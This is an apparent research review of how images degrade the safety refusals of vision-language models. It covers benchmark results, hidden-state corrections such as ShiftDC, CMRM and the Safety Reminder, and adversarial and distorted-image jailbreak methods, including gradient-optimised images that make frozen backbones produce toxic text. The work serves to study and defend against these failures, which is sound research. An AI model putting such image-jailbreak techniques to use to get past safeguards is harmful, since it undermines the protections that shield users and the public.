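*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang et al., 2024, a different group from the one behind MM-SafetyBench) mainly examines how the presence of an image affects safety. It uses VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the requests as text alone, 61.53% with the pictures and 56.87% with a blank image. When a written caption replaced the picture, the figure was 5.52%. LLaVA's developers trained its language weights, so these results don't show what a frozen model would do, but LLaVA clearly could still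 refuse these requests as text.

The effect varies widely between models. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also used VLSafe and found an attack success rate of 76.33% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 2.33% on both MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen2-VL-7B, neither of which has a frozen backbone. Even for LLaVA-1.5 the evidence conflicts. An unrelated photograph had little effect on it in the small MM-SafetyBench trial, though that trial used different requests and a different judge.

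An irrelevant image can make a model refuse more. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of the ten models refused over 90% of directly harmful text requests whatever image came with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with no image to 76.9% with a harmful one. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% with no image and between 88% and 99% with any image, even a blank one. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) likewise reports that images unrelated to a request change how readily models refuse, even when the prompt tells them to ignore the image. These findings aren't specific to frozen models, but they suggest that images don't have one fixed effect on refusal that a single correction could undo in every model.

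### Measuring the shift

Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted hidden states from the last layer of LLaVA and a similar model, ShareGPT4V. Inputs with an image, including a blank one, formed separate groups from text-only inputs. Adding an image therefore shifts the hidden states, but a model has to represent a picture somehow, so we would expect a difference even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

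To see whether the shift affects safety, researchers need a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to it. The standard method is a difference of means. They run two sets of inputs, A and B, through the model and record the hidden state at the last position of each input, where the answer begins. They then average within each set and subtract:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, used this formula twice. First they took harmless text requests as A and harmful text requests as B, which gave a safety direction, s, pointing from harmful towards harmless. Then they took harmful requests with images as A and the same requests with captions in place of the images as B. This gave the shift that the images cause, m. The cosine similarity between m and s measures how far the shift points towards the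 harmless side:

cos(m, s) = (m · s) / (|m| |s|)

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands. If harmless text requests average (4, 2) and harmful ones average (0, 2), then s = (4, 0), and a larger first number means that a request looks safer. Take one harmful request whose hidden state is (1, 2) with a caption and (4, 6) with the picture. The shift is m = (3, 4), and

cos(m, s) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6

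The picture raises the first number from 1 to 4, the average for harmless requests. It also raises the second number, which is unrelated to safety in this example and might describe what is in the picture.

In the real models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the frozen MiniGPT-4-7B, the similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for requests that didn't. This difference is partly a result of the method, because Zou and colleagues sorted the requests by outcome before measuring. As with FigStep's embedding plots, the hidden states may partly reflect an answer the model is already about to give.

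They also trained simple linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their hidden states. In the middle layers of both models, a classifier trained and tested on text was right about 90% of the time. When they applied it to requests with images, it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. One would expect this if images move the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

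However, a new classifier trained on image inputs reached only about 65%. If images had shifted the hidden states of all requests by the same amount, this classifier could have learned the new boundary and performed as well as the one for text. So the images both shifted the hidden states and made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, at least for a linear classifier. The harmful requests in this test came from MM-SafetyBench, which puts the harmful content in the picture, and the model may not have fully recognized that content as harmful.

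### Correcting a frozen model

Correcting the hidden states works as a causal test because it leaves the weights unchanged. If refusals return, the weights could still produce them. A frozen model's refusals of text already show this, so the test is mainly of interest for showing what kind of correction restores refusals.

Zou and colleagues call their method ShiftDC. The model first writes a caption of the picture. The software then runs the request with the caption, compares the hidden states with those for the picture, and removes the part of the difference that lies along the safety direction:

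corrected state = x − ((m · s) / |s|²) s

Here x is the hidden state with the picture, and m is the shift for this request. In the example above, the part to remove is (12/16) × (4, 0) = (3, 0), which leaves (1, 6). The first number returns to its value with the caption, while the second keeps whatever the picture added.

On MiniGPT-4-7B, the correction reduced attack success with MM-SafetyBench's typographic images from 72.0% to 43.3%. The rate fell from 57% to 15% in the eight plainly harmful scenarios, but only from 96% to 89% in the five political and advice scenarios. The score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, was 20.4 before the correction and 20.5 after it. The main drawback is that the model takes longer to answer, because it has to write a caption and process a second input first.

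The method has the model describe the picture in words, which its safety training covers, and takes the corrected state's position along the safety direction entirely from the caption version. It therefore doesn't recover a judgment of harm from the image vectors. This fits the distribution-shift explanation well, and also fits the classifier's poor performance on image inputs.

One of the paper's other figures is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and they report a success rate of only 12.5% for FigStep on MiniGPT-4 before any correction, so nearly nine in ten answers contained such a phrase. Chen, Han and colleagues had found refusal phrases in 0.14% of MiniGPT-4's answers to typographic images. The two groups may have used different backbones or prompts, but the gap is large enough that someone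 should repeat the ShiftDC result on a frozen model before anyone relies on it.

### Corrections on LLaVA

The largest reported improvement comes from CMRM (cross-modality representation manipulation), the method that Liu, Shang and colleagues developed. It uses a meaningless image, such as a blank one, to estimate what an image does to the hidden states just by being there, and then reverses that effect:

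corrected state = h(image) + α (h(text only) − h(meaningless image))

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers either computed a separate correction for each request or used one common direction taken from a set of examples. The paper's formula for the final step has the opposite sign, which looks like a mistake because it would push the hidden states further away from text.

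Applying a separate correction for each request reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.91% for text alone. Using a common direction, the same for every request, reduced it to 5.41%. Since the common direction carries no information about the particular request, the model's hidden states must already have contained what it needed to refuse. That makes sense for VLSafe, where the harmful content is in the text.

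CMRM makes the hidden states more like those for text, so it should help less when the harmful content is in the picture and the text gives no reason to refuse. Later results fit this prediction. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, applied CMRM to a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B whose language weights had low-rank additions. Over seven tests, the average unsafe rate fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%. On three sets from HADES, a collection of harmful text requests with accompanying images, the rate fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. On FigStep, where the text is innocuous, it rose from 59.0% to 62.8%.

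*VLM-Guard* (2025), which appeared between those two papers, also uses a blank image to show how the gap between image and text representations affects safety. It leaves the gap's effect on other abilities, such as reasoning and understanding, to later research.

### Making image vectors more like text

Yang and colleagues compared several LLaVA-style models and found that the unsafe rate was higher in models whose image and text vectors were further apart, with a correlation of 0.71. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. They then tried to prevent the shift by training the connector differently, and this experiment is better evidence.

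Their method, ReGap, adds a second term to the usual training objective:

total loss = caption loss + α × average squared distance between image and text vectors

The new term rewards vectors that resemble word embeddings. In the original LLaVA, image vectors were over 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. The objective has no safety component, and the training data includes no refusals.

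On MiniGPT-4, the average unsafe rate over the three HADES sets fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. Yang and colleagues trained this model with the official code, which keeps the backbone frozen, although they don't state that it was frozen. If it was, two models with identical language weights differed by 24 percentage points only because their connectors produced different outputs. That also supports the view that the connector is responsible.

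Some of the drop may have another cause. The biggest improvement, from 59.5% to 14.8%, was on adversarial images, which an attacker optimises against a particular model. Retraining the connector may have broken the attack without making the model more likely to refuse. On the other two sets, the average fell from 52% to 38%. Part of the official training data was also missing. Both versions of the model gave meaningless replies to FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, so there is no usable test of harmful content inside images. The researchers also did not report how well the new MiniGPT-4 handled harmless tasks.

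ReGap had a smaller effect on LLaVA, lowering its average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 44.8%. The text-only language model's rate was 12.4%, so ReGap closed about 15% of the gap. It made almost no difference on FigStep.

### Refusals that come late

Tang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA and Qwen2-VL sometimes begin a harmful answer and only later warn against it or try to retract it, which they call delayed safety awareness. Distribution shift is a natural explanation. When the answer begins, the harmful content is only in the image. A few sentences later, the model has written that content out, and each new word depends on the text so far, which now resembles what the model learned to refuse.

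Their defence, the Safety Reminder, makes the model refuse earlier by inserting a soft prompt of four learned vectors into the unfinished answer. In training, the researchers started the model on a harmful answer, inserted the vectors and adjusted them until a refusal followed, without changing the model's weights. They also used harmless answers, which the model had to continue normally. In use, a small classifier checks the hidden states every 16 tokens and triggers the reminder if it puts the probability of harm above 90%.

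LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate fell from 76.05% to 3.22% over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe, and from 94.17% to 3.59% on adversarial images. Generation slowed by about a tenth. The third model in the study was MiniGPT-v2, so the study has no result for a frozen backbone.

The table sets out the main results. The rows use different requests and judges, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable.

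| Method and model | Language weights | Unsafe answers | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC, MiniGPT-4 | Frozen | 72.0% → 43.3% (typographic images) | MM-Vet 20.4 → 20.5 |
| ReGap, MiniGPT-4 | Frozen in the official code | 54.4% → 30.1% (HADES) | Not reported |
| ShiftDC, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Trained | 69.3% → 39.7% (typographic images) | MM-Vet 30.5 → 30.4 |
| ReGap, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Trained | 50.4% → 44.8% (seven tests) | Average of ten benchmarks 49.6 → 48.5 |
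| CMRM, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Trained | 61.53% → 3.15% (VLSafe) | LLaVA-Bench 79.2 → 77.3, ScienceQA 68.0 → 66.1 |
| Safety Reminder, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Trained | 76.05% → 3.22% (three benchmarks) | MM-Vet 31.4 → 31.0, harmless requests refused 0.46% → 1.83% |
| Safety Reminder, Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained | 19.93% → 0.67% (three benchmarks) | MM-Vet 59.0 → 55.8, harmless requests refused 1.38% → 4.59% |

The most dramatic results all come from models whose language weights were not frozen. They show that training on images hadn't erased LLaVA's refusals, but they provide little evidence about frozen models.

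### Restored refusals or new ones

A correction can make a model refuse harmful requests without showing why it had failed to refuse before. Tang and colleagues' comparison includes an example, AdaShield, a defence that adds a written safety warning to the prompt. On MiniGPT-v2, it reduced attack success to zero on all three benchmarks of harmful requests. This does not count as restoring lost refusals, because the share of harmless requests that the model refused also rose, from 11.92% to 75.87%.

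CMRM's correction seems to do more than undo the effect of the image. On a second dataset, made of prompts that people had written to get around safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of the prompts as text alone, 21.52% with pictures and 4.55% with pictures after correction. A method that only restored the text-only behaviour would have left the rate near 12.73%.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes the same difficulty in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, none of which has a frozen backbone. Adding a refusal direction taken from text made these models refuse unsafe requests with images more often, so the direction carries over from text to images. It also made them refuse harmless requests more often, and this problem generally grew with the strength of the added direction.

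ShiftDC withstands this objection best, and its results on the frozen MiniGPT-4 are the most informative. It had a large effect only in the plainly harmful scenarios, whereas a method that simply imposed refusals should have had one in every scenario. The correction restored few refusals in the political and advice scenarios because there were few to restore: the uncorrected model already failed about 95% of the time on text.

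The size of the effect is also about right, since attack success in the plainly harmful scenarios was 15% after correction, close to the 17% when a caption replaced the picture. Using captions alone would be about as safe, but captions lose visual detail, and the model's MM-Vet score fell from 20.4 to 15.6 when it had only captions. Zou and colleagues also asked the model whether harmless requests were harmful. After correction, MiniGPT-4's false alarm rate rose by 0.7 percentage points on one dataset and did not rise on two others.

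A stricter test would apply the correction in reverse, adding the image-induced shift to the hidden states of harmful text-only requests to see whether the model stops refusing. Researchers could repeat this with random shifts of the same size. If only the image-induced shift stopped the refusals, that would be much stronger evidence that it causes the failures.

### Why a larger shift can make an attack fail

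If refusals fail because images lie outside the safety data, stranger images should presumably make better attacks. In *Why does weak-OOD help?* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that this holds only up to a point. They tested three published attacks that distort or clutter images to an adjustable degree on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6. In every case, a mild change raised attack success and a stronger one brought it down again.

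Their explanation is that an attack works only if the model understands the request and fails to refuse it. Models learn to understand images from enormous collections of pictures, many of them blurred, cluttered or oddly laid out, so a mild distortion does little to impair their understanding. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly of familiar attacks, so even a small change can produce an image that the training doesn't cover. A severe distortion also impairs understanding, and the model can't give a harmful answer to a request it can't make out.

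In one experiment, researchers scrambled the images in MM-SafetyBench and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. With the mildest scrambling, the model's refusal rate fell from 84.11% to 73.52%, but its recognition of harm hardly changed. When asked directly whether the requests were harmful, it said yes to 38.80% before scrambling and 37.64% after. With the strongest scrambling, it refused 63.08% of the requests and called 34.02% harmful.

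Refusals kept falling as the distortion grew, but mild distortion makes the more effective attack because a heavily scrambled image often gets neither a refusal nor a useful answer. The result is therefore compatible with distribution shift if we also account for the limits of the model's understanding.

The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses, however. Before any scrambling, GPT-4o-mini refused 84% of the requests but called only 39% of them harmful when asked. Its refusals therefore depend on something other than the judgment that this question measures, so a stable answer to the question may not mean that the model's understanding was stable. Zhou and colleagues also examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the mildest scrambling moved them furthest from the region associated with refusal, while the next level up moved them least. They take this as a sign that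 the link between distortion and refusal is complicated.

None of the models in that study is known to have a frozen backbone, and their developers have probably trained them on at least some harmful images. A frozen model's refusal training contained no images, so even an undistorted picture falls outside it. Distorting the picture can't help an attacker much and can easily make it harder for the model to read. That would explain why, in the FigStep experiments, handwriting and random fonts made the attack on MiniGPT-4 less successful, while a little distortion helped on GPT-4o and the other commercial models.

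## The view that the trained connector changes the model's behaviour

Developers train the connector that produces the image vectors, and this training may favour vectors that make the backbone more compliant. The frozen model would then refuse less often even though its weights stay the same, much as a chat model does when a user writes a clever prompt. This view differs from the distribution-shift explanation, in which image vectors are simply inputs that safety training did not cover.

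The comparison with prompts dates from the introduction of the design. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder to feed a frozen language model of 7 billion parameters, and described the result as a kind of image-conditional prefix tuning. Ordinary prefix tuning adapts a language model to a task, such as summarising, by training a few vectors that precede the input and changing nothing else. Those vectors are the same for every input, whereas in a vision-language model a network computes them from the picture.

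### What the training rewards

In models such as MiniGPT-4, which put image vectors into the text sequence, training minimises this loss:

L(φ) = − Σₜ log f(aₜ | [P(E(x)); emb(q); emb(a₁ … aₜ₋₁)])

Here φ stands for the weights of the connector P, and aₜ is token number t of the answer in the training data. The loss is small when the backbone f gives every token of that answer a high probability. If v is the connector's output, P(E(x)), each training step makes the change

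φ ← φ − η · (∂L/∂v) · (∂v/∂φ)

where η is a small step size. The frozen weights affect the result through ∂L/∂v, which measures how the backbone's predictions respond to a change in v, but the step leaves them alone.

A connector can lower the training loss by passing on what is in the picture. It can also lower it by making the backbone more inclined to give descriptions and answers, whatever the picture shows. In MiniGPT-4, this general effect could come from the constant that the linear layer adds to each image vector. The constant is the same for every picture, so it amounts to a soft prompt mixed into the image.

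That soft prompt could also plausibly work against refusals. A text-only chat model that gets a question about a picture will often apologise and explain that it can't see images. The training answers are all descriptions, so training has to make that apology less likely. Refusals of harmful requests tend to open with similar words, so they may become less likely too. This is a conjecture, but the effect would not require harmful training data.

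Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested how much a constant prefix can change a model's behaviour by training versions of their model with every image blacked out, so that the encoder could learn only one fixed prefix. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, these versions scored 26.2% after training on captions and 39.1% after training that included VQAv2 questions. With real images, the scores were 29.5% and 48.4%. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore possible without visible images, presumably because the prefix made the backbone give short, likely answers. The backbone had no safety training, so the experiment can't show how a prefix affects refusals.

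Models with inserted cross-attention layers have the same kind of loss, with φ now covering the new layers, their gates and the module that condenses the image. The connector has more direct control here. Suppose the backbone's tendency to refuse depends on how far the hidden state h points in some direction r. If c is the output of the cross-attention, the new layer changes that quantity to

h′ · r = h · r + tanh(α) (c · r)

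If h · r = 2, c · r = −3 and tanh(α) = 0.5, the refusal signal falls from 2 to 0.5. The loss doesn't penalise this unless some training answer is a refusal. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) draws the same contrast between a prefix, which acts through the pretrained attention layers, and inserted modules, which add vectors directly to the hidden states.

### What a prefix can do to a frozen transformer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does inside a single attention layer. Let t be the layer's output at some text position without a prefix. Adding one prefix vector s changes it to

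t′ = a · (W s) + (1 − a) · t

where W is a frozen matrix and a is the share of attention that the position gives to the prefix. If a word drew twice as much attention as another before, it still does. The prefix only scales down the attention to the text and adds a push in the direction W s, which doesn't depend on the text.

The prefix can weaken or cancel a signal that promotes refusal. Suppose one number in t promotes refusal and equals 1, while the corresponding number in W s is −1. If the prefix takes 30% of the attention, the result is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4. If it takes 50%, the result is zero.

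Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Training a prefix to make it sort in descending order gave 0% accuracy, while retraining all the weights gave 85%. Another had learned four tasks and picked among them at random, because its input didn't indicate which one to do. With a prefix trained for one of those tasks, it did that task correctly at least 90% of the time. A prefix could also combine two known tasks, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but a prefix trained for a counting task that needed a new skill reached only 1%.

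For the backbone, answering a harmful request is more like selecting a known task than learning a new one. It could continue almost any text before its safety training, and it still follows harmless instructions. The limits that Petrov and colleagues found therefore offer little protection. They would matter more to a developer who wanted to use a connector to teach the backbone a new kind of caution.

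Other theoretical work also finds limits on what prompts can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks a model is facing, and concludes that prompting can't achieve some tasks unless the weights change. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, no prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer learn certain datasets of just two examples.

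Some later results seem to contradict this, but they prove only that a suitable prefix exists, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary caption training to find one. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that a suitable prefix can make a pretrained transformer approximate any continuous function on sequences. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove something similar for a single attention layer with random weights, though their prefix can require many vectors or very large ones.

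Image vectors can also do more than the single-layer formula implies. A shift in one layer's output changes the next layer's input, and so can change what that layer attends to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured attention in full-sized language models and found that prefixes altered it considerably, more so when the prefix was long compared with the input. A short question after 32 image vectors is such a case. In InstructBLIP, the image vectors also depend on the question, so the direction of the shift can differ between requests.

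### Learned inputs that weaken refusals

Experiments on text-only models show that learned vectors can weaken refusals while the weights stay frozen. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) optimised vectors to accompany harmful requests in models including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. A single set of vectors, optimised on half of the requests, worked on close to 100% of the other half. The scoring was generous, since it counted a request as a success if any version of the vectors produced an answer without a stock refusal phrase. Even so, one fixed input could prevent most refusals, including for requests not used in the optimisation.

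Schwinn and colleagues were looking for such vectors, whereas developers of vision-language models aren't. An appendix to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports an experiment closer to the developers' situation. The researchers kept Llama-2-7b-Chat frozen and trained a prefix for it on about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers, after removing examples related to safety. GPT-4 then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The share with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 24.8%, although the training data was harmless. Training all the weights on the same data raised it to only 16.1%.

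This is the best evidence that the mechanism is realistic, because connector training also uses harmless examples in which the model complies. The parallel isn't exact, because prefix tuning supplies learned vectors to every layer, while a connector like MiniGPT-4's supplies them only at the input. The prefix-tuning instructions also covered many kinds of task. InstructBLIP's training data does too, to some extent, but MiniGPT-4's instructions were all requests to describe a picture.

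Not every learned prefix weakens refusals. When the same researchers trained one on ten examples that present the model as an absolutely obedient assistant, the share of answers with the worst score stayed at 0%, compared with 72.1% when they trained all the weights. A prefix trained on 100 openly harmful examples raised the share to 42.4%, compared with 80.0% for full training. A connector's effect on refusals may therefore depend heavily on its training data, and one can't infer it from the design alone.

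### Testing with blank images

If the connector has learned to induce compliance, any image should weaken refusals, including a blank one, because every image activates the connector. If refusals fail only because harmful content arrives in a form the model doesn't recognise as harmful, a blank image should have no effect on a harmful request written as text. The increase in attack success with an image can be split accordingly:

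I − T = (B − T) + (I − B)

T is again the text-only baseline, B is the rate with a blank image, and I is the rate with the image of interest. The first bracket measures the effect of having any image, and the second measures the effect of what the image shows.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, the paper that introduced HADES. They used a frozen model, MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat-7B, and 750 harmful requests in five categories. The full request was always in the text, and an AI classifier judged the answers.

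| Condition | Harmful answers, out of 750 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat on its own | 1 (0.13%) |
| MiniGPT-4, text only | 21 (2.80%) |
| MiniGPT-4, blank image | 66 (8.80%) |
| MiniGPT-4, photograph related to the harmful request | 176 (23.47%) |

The blank image raised attack success by 6 percentage points, and the harmful photograph raised it by another 14.7. The first increase is too large to be chance. Its margin of error is about 2.3 points, or somewhat more because the requests come in groups of three on the same subject. The blank image raised attack success in four of the five categories. In the fifth, self-harm, harmful answers fell from two to none.

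A blank image weakens this frozen model's refusals and accounts for about 29% of the total increase. This is evidence that harmful content need not arrive through the image, though the model still gave no harmful answer to over 90% of requests. The FigStep experiments also suggest a modest effect. A picture of the original question with a polite request to answer it did little better than plain text, whereas a connector that induced general compliance should have made a much bigger difference.

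The first two rows of the table should be equal, but MiniGPT-4 gave 20 more harmful answers than its backbone, probably because of a different conversation template or system prompt. If the template also changed between the text-only and blank-image conditions, some of the 45 extra harmful answers with a blank image may not be due to the image vectors.

The wording around an image can substantially affect how often a model refuses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, with no image in any condition. The model refused 24% of the questions when a system message asked it to respond to the text, and 40% when the message also referred to an attached file that didn't exist.

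The larger increase with the harmful photographs is also unclear. Unlike the blank image, they show something harmful, but they are also photographs, which is what the connector was trained on. If training taught the connector to induce compliance, ordinary photographs should increase compliance more than a blank image does. Testing an unrelated, harmless photograph would have settled this, but Li and colleagues didn't include one.

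*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used unrelated photographs, blank images, random noise and generated illustrations to test models including InstructBLIP, whose language backbone is frozen. The type of image made little difference. However, the study combined the images with 5,000 text prompts selected because they had already got past the refusals of several language models. It had no text-only condition, so the result can't show whether images in general weakened refusals or had no effect.

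Hidden states give some support to the idea that any image affects the model. When Zou and colleagues measured how pictures shift the hidden states of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, they found that even blank images moved the states for harmful requests towards the harmless side. A prefix produces this kind of constant shift, and CMRM's success with one common correction on LLaVA is also consistent with such a shift.

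In models that aren't frozen, a blank image can make attacks more or less successful. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that a blank canvas raised attack success from 37% to 76% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B, but lowered it from 18% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also made Claude refuse 63% of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 12%. Input length doesn't explain such effects in at least one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 86% of the sensitive questions with a large blank canvas but 54% with either filler text of the same length or no addition. These results suggest that how a model responds to the presence of an image depends on how it was trained, as the connector view would predict. But the developers of these models trained more than a connector, so the same may not be true of frozen models.

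### Separating a learned effect from an unfamiliar input

If a blank image disturbs the backbone's refusals, the connector may have learned something about compliance, or the image's vectors may simply be unfamiliar to the backbone, which would be another form of distribution shift. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by varying the connector while keeping the backbone, the encoder and the test images the same.

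None of the experiments above does this. Two studies from earlier sections come closest. Lee and colleagues' connectors suppressed written reasoning in frozen models, but the study didn't test refusals. Yang and colleagues' ReGap made MiniGPT-4 safer by changing the connector's loss, but the new loss pulled image vectors closer to text, so reduced distribution shift explains the improvement at least as well as a weaker push towards compliance does.

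A direct test would pair one well-aligned chat model with three connectors in turn. The first would be random and untrained, with its output scaled to the usual size. The second would be trained on images with captions only, and the third on the same images with questions and helpful answers. Researchers would then send each model the same harmful text with no image, a blank image and an unrelated photograph, keeping the template and system prompt fixed. They would need to count useless replies separately, since the random connector would probably produce many.

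If unfamiliar vectors are enough to disrupt refusals, the random connector should weaken them most, and the effect should shrink during training as the image vectors become more like text. If connectors learn to induce compliance, the random connector should have little effect, and the one trained on helpful answers should weaken refusals most. Testing copies of each connector saved during training would show whether refusals weaken as the model gets better at answering.

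Researchers could also test this view without any new training, by averaging the image vectors that MiniGPT-4 produces for thousands of ordinary photographs and putting that average in front of harmful text requests. The average would contain almost nothing about any particular picture but would keep whatever the connector adds to all of them. If it weakened the model's refusals, and random vectors of the same size did not, the connector would have learned to add something that acts as a prompt to comply.

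## The view that images give attackers an easier input to optimise

Even if a language backbone keeps all the refusal behaviour it learned, an attacker might still find an image that makes it comply with a harmful request. On this view, the failure is one of adversarial robustness, a network's ability to withstand inputs optimised to make it fail. To create an adversarial image, the attacker repeatedly works out which small pixel changes would make a harmful answer more likely and applies them.

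Researchers have studied this weakness in image classifiers for over a decade without removing it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, cite a public ranking of defences on a simple image-recognition task. Between October 2020 and August 2023, the best accuracy under attack rose only from 65.88% to 70.69%, even among classifiers built specifically to resist attacks. If vision-language models share the weakness, preserving the backbone perfectly won't protect them.

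### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attacker can use the same mathematics as a developer who trains a connector. The developer keeps the images fixed and changes the connector's weights. The attacker keeps all the weights fixed and changes the image x, using

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂v) · (∂v/∂x)

Here v is the connector's output and L is a loss that falls as the attacker's preferred answer becomes more likely. Freezing the backbone fixes its weights, but anyone who has them can still compute this gradient. It shows, for every pixel at once, whether a brighter or darker value would lower the loss. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient accurately predicts how such changes affect the loss.

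Words can't change by tiny amounts, so a gradient can mislead an attacker who is choosing between them. Suppose the loss depends on one number v and equals (v − 0.4)². By adjusting an image, an attacker can move v gradually to 0.4, where the loss is zero. Now suppose the only available words have v = −1, 0 and 1, and the current word is 1. The loss there is 0.36 and the slope is 1.2, which predicts that switching to −1 will lower the loss by 2.4 and switching to 0 will lower it by 1.2. Switching to −1 actually raises the loss to 1.96, while switching to 0 lowers it to 0.16. The prediction fails because the slope changes over such a large jump, so an attacker has to run the model on many candidate words to see which ones help.

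There are also far more possible images than texts of similar length. An image takes up 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input, so Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compare images with 32-word texts. They calculate that the number of possible images has over 360,000 digits, while the number of such texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 129.

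Schwinn and colleagues used learned vectors to overcome most refusals in text-only chat models, but they had to feed the vectors directly into the model. Ordinary users of such models can only type words. An image input lets users feed unusual vectors to the backbone by uploading a file, although they still need an image that produces suitable vectors.

### One image for many requests

Qi and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both with a frozen Vicuna-13B backbone. They collected 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and optimised images to make the model more likely to produce those sentences, rather than to answer any particular request. Some images could take any pixel values, while others had to stay close to a picture of a panda. The researchers then paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each instruction from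 MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand.

| Input to MiniGPT-4 | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, closest to the panda | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, any pixel values | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, no image | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

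The attack also worked for disinformation and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover. Qi and colleagues compare it to prompt tuning, which can also change a frozen model's general behaviour from a few examples.

The percentages fit a division of the 40 instructions into 13, 9, 15 and 3, so the last column covers only three. Pooling all 400 answers gives a success rate of about 40% with the benign image, 67% with the most panda-like optimised image and 82% with the unrestricted one. The ten answers to each instruction tend to be similar, so it's safer to treat this as a sample of 40. Even then, the margin of error on the 42-point rise from 40% to 82% is only about 19 points.

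The study compares optimised images with a benign image and reports no text-only results, so it measures the effect of optimising an image but not the effect of adding one to a text prompt. With the benign image, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to half of the violence and crime instructions. Part of that may be an effect of having any image, as with the blank image in the HADES experiment. The prompt format may matter too. MiniGPT-4's default system message tells the model to expect an image, and InstructBLIP passes the request to Vicuna without a conversation template.

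Qi and colleagues also ran a larger, automated test with 1,225 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. The Perspective API, a classifier, scored each continuation for six kinds of toxicity, and they counted a continuation as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. They included a third model, LLaVA with Llama-2-13B-Chat. LLaVA's language weights are usually trained, but the researchers froze them to keep Llama 2's strong safety training intact.

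| Model | Frozen backbone | Toxic with a benign image | Toxic with the most effective optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 34.8% | 67.2% |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-13B | 34.2% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA (modified) | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 9.2% | 52.3% |

The Llama 2 result matters most here. The backbone's weights stayed frozen, and it rarely produced toxic text with an ordinary image, but the optimised image made more than half of its continuations toxic.

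The effect was smaller on 1,000 harmful prompts that people had written to test a chat model. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's answers when the prompts came with a clean image and 20.7% to 24.7% when they came with an optimised one. Such classifiers miss many harmful answers, so these figures may be too low.

### How much weaker text attacks are

For comparison, Qi and colleagues filled the 32 image positions with optimised words. The text search used about twelve times as much computing as the image search and still ended with a higher loss. On the 40 instructions, its pooled success rate was about 46%, hardly above the benign image's 40%. On violence and crime, its rate was 24.0% against the benign image's 50.1%, but with 15 instructions that difference could be chance. The text attack did better on toxic continuations, reaching 54.8%. Qi and colleagues caution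 that a better method of searching over words might narrow the gap.

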